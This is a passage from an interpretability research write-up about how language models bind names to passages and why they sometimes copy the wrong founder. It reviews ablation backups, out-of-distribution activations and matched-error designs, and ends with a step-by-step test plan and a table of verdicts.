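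Other heads may also take over after an ablation. In GPT-2 small, the three heads that copy the right name in the Mary-and-John sentences have eight known backups, which is why removing only the three does so little harm. Gong and colleagues report that removing the backups as well did 1.9 times as much damage as the separate effects of the heads would suggest. To find backups, the team measured how much each head's importance grows once a set $S$ of other heads is gone:

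$$\text{growth}(u) = \text{effect of removing } u \text{ without } S \;-\; \text{effect of removing } u \text{ with } S \text{ present}$$

This score separated the eight backups from other heads with an AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact model. In the institutes example, researchers could remove the induction heads, rank the remaining heads by growth, and remove the top ones too before ruling out copying. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found that such compensation is common in later layers but usually incomplete, so a small effect from the first ablation may still be evidence of copying.

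Some heads suppress copying, so they can appear to promote true answers. When a prompt falsely states that Australia's official language is Indonesian, strengthening certain heads makes GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B more likely to complete the sentence with the true answer. Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, found that these heads also suppressed the true answer when the prompt stated it. A head like this might suppress "Moreau" when the model wrongly answers "Moreau", and "Okafor" when it correctly answers "Okafor". Researchers who looked only at errors could easily conclude that the head detects the wrong founder.

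### Unnatural activations and longer names

*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) reports that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range that a model produces on its own. This can be harmless, but it can also produce the expected answer by activating a pathway that the model never uses on ordinary text.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted such pathways in four models. The pathways did nothing on ordinary test prompts, and the researchers could switch them off to see which successful interventions depended on them. On a task with gendered pronouns, two standard measures of how far a patched activation lies from ordinary ones did worse than chance at identifying these false successes, with AUROCs of 0.21 to 0.46. A better method held later neurons to the values they take in ordinary runs with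 the same answer and measured how much of the effect disappeared. Its AUROCs were 0.82 to 1.00 when the planted pathway pushed individual neurons out of their usual range, but it was less reliable when only the combination of values was unusual.

In the original GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on neurons outside their usual range. In Qwen2.5-7B, the figure was about 30% in one test of subject–verb agreement, but that test used an intervention optimized to change the answer while avoiding the directions known to carry the relevant information. A marker swap isn't optimized to change the answer, so it may be less likely to activate an unused pathway. It still adds an artificial vector, so researchers should keep that vector at its measured size and confirm the result with activations from real runs.

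Most of these experiments also used names or answers of one token. Chen and colleagues compared longer answers by their first tokens, and left out questions where the right and wrong answers began with the same token. A comparison of first tokens is weak evidence of whether the model would finish the name correctly. He and colleagues tested both one- and two-token names in Qwen3-8B and counted whole names. Copying depended mainly on two groups of layers in the second half of the model, one around layer 20 and the other near the end. Their results suggest that at a layer between the two groups, a patch might be applied when the model has only partly retrieved the name. It would be safest to start with one-token founders, then repeat the tests with longer names, patching every token of a name and scoring the complete answer.

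### Errors need their own trials

The main binding experiments analysed mostly correct answers. The lookback study used only stories for which the model answered correctly, and Gemma-2-9B made essentially no errors on the box swaps. When patching changes the answer from "Petrov" to "Moreau", it shows that a positional signal can determine the answer, but not that a blurred signal caused an error the model made without patching.

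*Legible Failures* and Guo and colleagues' *Why Retrieval-Augmented Generation Fails* both examined errors directly, but neither tested whether the model had matched on words or on markers. No published study appears to have tested this on wrong-passage answers.

Memory research offers a model for such a study. People and animals asked to recall one of several items sometimes report another, which researchers call a swap error. *Setting up for failure* (2025) describes training decoders on trials without swap errors, then applying them to trials with swap errors to test whether the neural activity looks more like wrongly bound memories, a misread cue, or selection of the wrong item. In both an artificial network and recordings from macaques, the analysis suggested that the errors arose late in the trial and not from wrongly bound memories. In the institute example, the three possibilities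 correspond roughly to mixed-up markers at the founders, a misread institute name, and a wrong choice among intact bindings.

Each error should be compared with a right answer that had a similar logit lead over the alternative. Suppose a random disturbance changes the gap between two founders' logits by an amount with a standard deviation of 1. It would reverse a lead of 0.3 about 38% of the time, but a lead of 3 only about 0.1% of the time. If the errors have small leads and the right answers have large ones, almost any intervention will seem to act specifically on errors.

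Chen and colleagues compared the same question with and without the user's opinion. For the institutes, it's better to match prompts on the number of passages, the position of the target and the size of the lead. An equivalent of Chen and colleagues' comparison would pair each error with a reworded prompt that the model gets right, but this would select the errors that rewording can fix and so favour the copying account from the start.

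Finding that different heads matter for errors and for right answers isn't enough to conclude that the mechanisms differ. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits for literal copying from five Pythia models, using common or rare tokens. The circuits contained different connections but worked about equally well on both kinds of token. The team also trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to use a memorized mapping after another, and there the same methods did detect two mechanisms. A study of wrong-passage answers could take the heads it finds on errors and test them on right answers. It could also try the whole procedure on a small model trained to copy after one cue and to use bindings after another.

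### From results to verdicts

The tests work best in this order:

1. Collect several hundred wrong-passage answers, using invented institutes, one-token founders and one template. At an error rate of 4%, 400 errors would take about 10,000 questions. Match each error with a right answer, and use half of the pairs to find layers and heads and the other half for testing.
2. On right answers, run the counterfactual pair with its missing-name control. Check that the marker swap changes the answer and that a random vector doesn't. If the swap fails here, it can't decide anything about this model's errors.
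3. Find the heads that add most to the wrong founder's lead, and measure both of their induction scores.
4. In each error, shift the heads' query and the founders' keys to the average markers for the right places. Also do this for the query and the keys separately, to tell a lookup failure from a storage failure.
5. In the same error, replace the wrong founder's keys with those from a run in which only the wording of that passage differs.
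6. Make both corrections together.
7. Remove the previous-token heads, the induction heads and then any backups, and compare the effects with those of closely matched random heads.
8. Repeat the tests with the founder before the institute, with longer names and on another model.

The measure for each error is the wrong founder's lead, $L = z(\text{Moreau}) - z(\text{Okafor})$, where $z$ is the logit. Counting only the answers that change can be misleading. Suppose Moreau leads by 0.8, correcting the markers reduces the lead by 0.5, and changing the wording reduces it by 0.6. Neither change alone fixes the answer, although both causes contributed to the error. If Moreau led by only 0.3, either change would fix the answer, and researchers who tried just one would miss the other cause.

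In the table, an effect means a fall in $L$ that is larger than the fall from a random change of the same size.

| Result on matched errors | Verdict |
|---|---|
| Correcting the markers has an effect, changing the wording doesn't, and removing induction heads lowers both founders about equally | Binding confusion |
| Changing the wording has an effect, correcting the markers doesn't, and removing induction heads lowers Moreau more than Okafor | Copying from a wrong match |
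| Correcting the markers affects some errors and changing the wording affects others | Both, in different answers |
| Both corrections have an effect on the same errors | Both, in the same answers |
| Neither has an effect, but the pointer heads attend to Okafor and copy it | Output failure: something later in the model favours Moreau |
| Only changing the stored name of the institute has an effect | Retrieval by name or a long match; a sentence that mentions Farrow near Moreau without linking them could separate the two |
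| Nothing has an effect, although the marker swap worked on right answers | Undecided; the cause may be in heads or directions that the tests missed |
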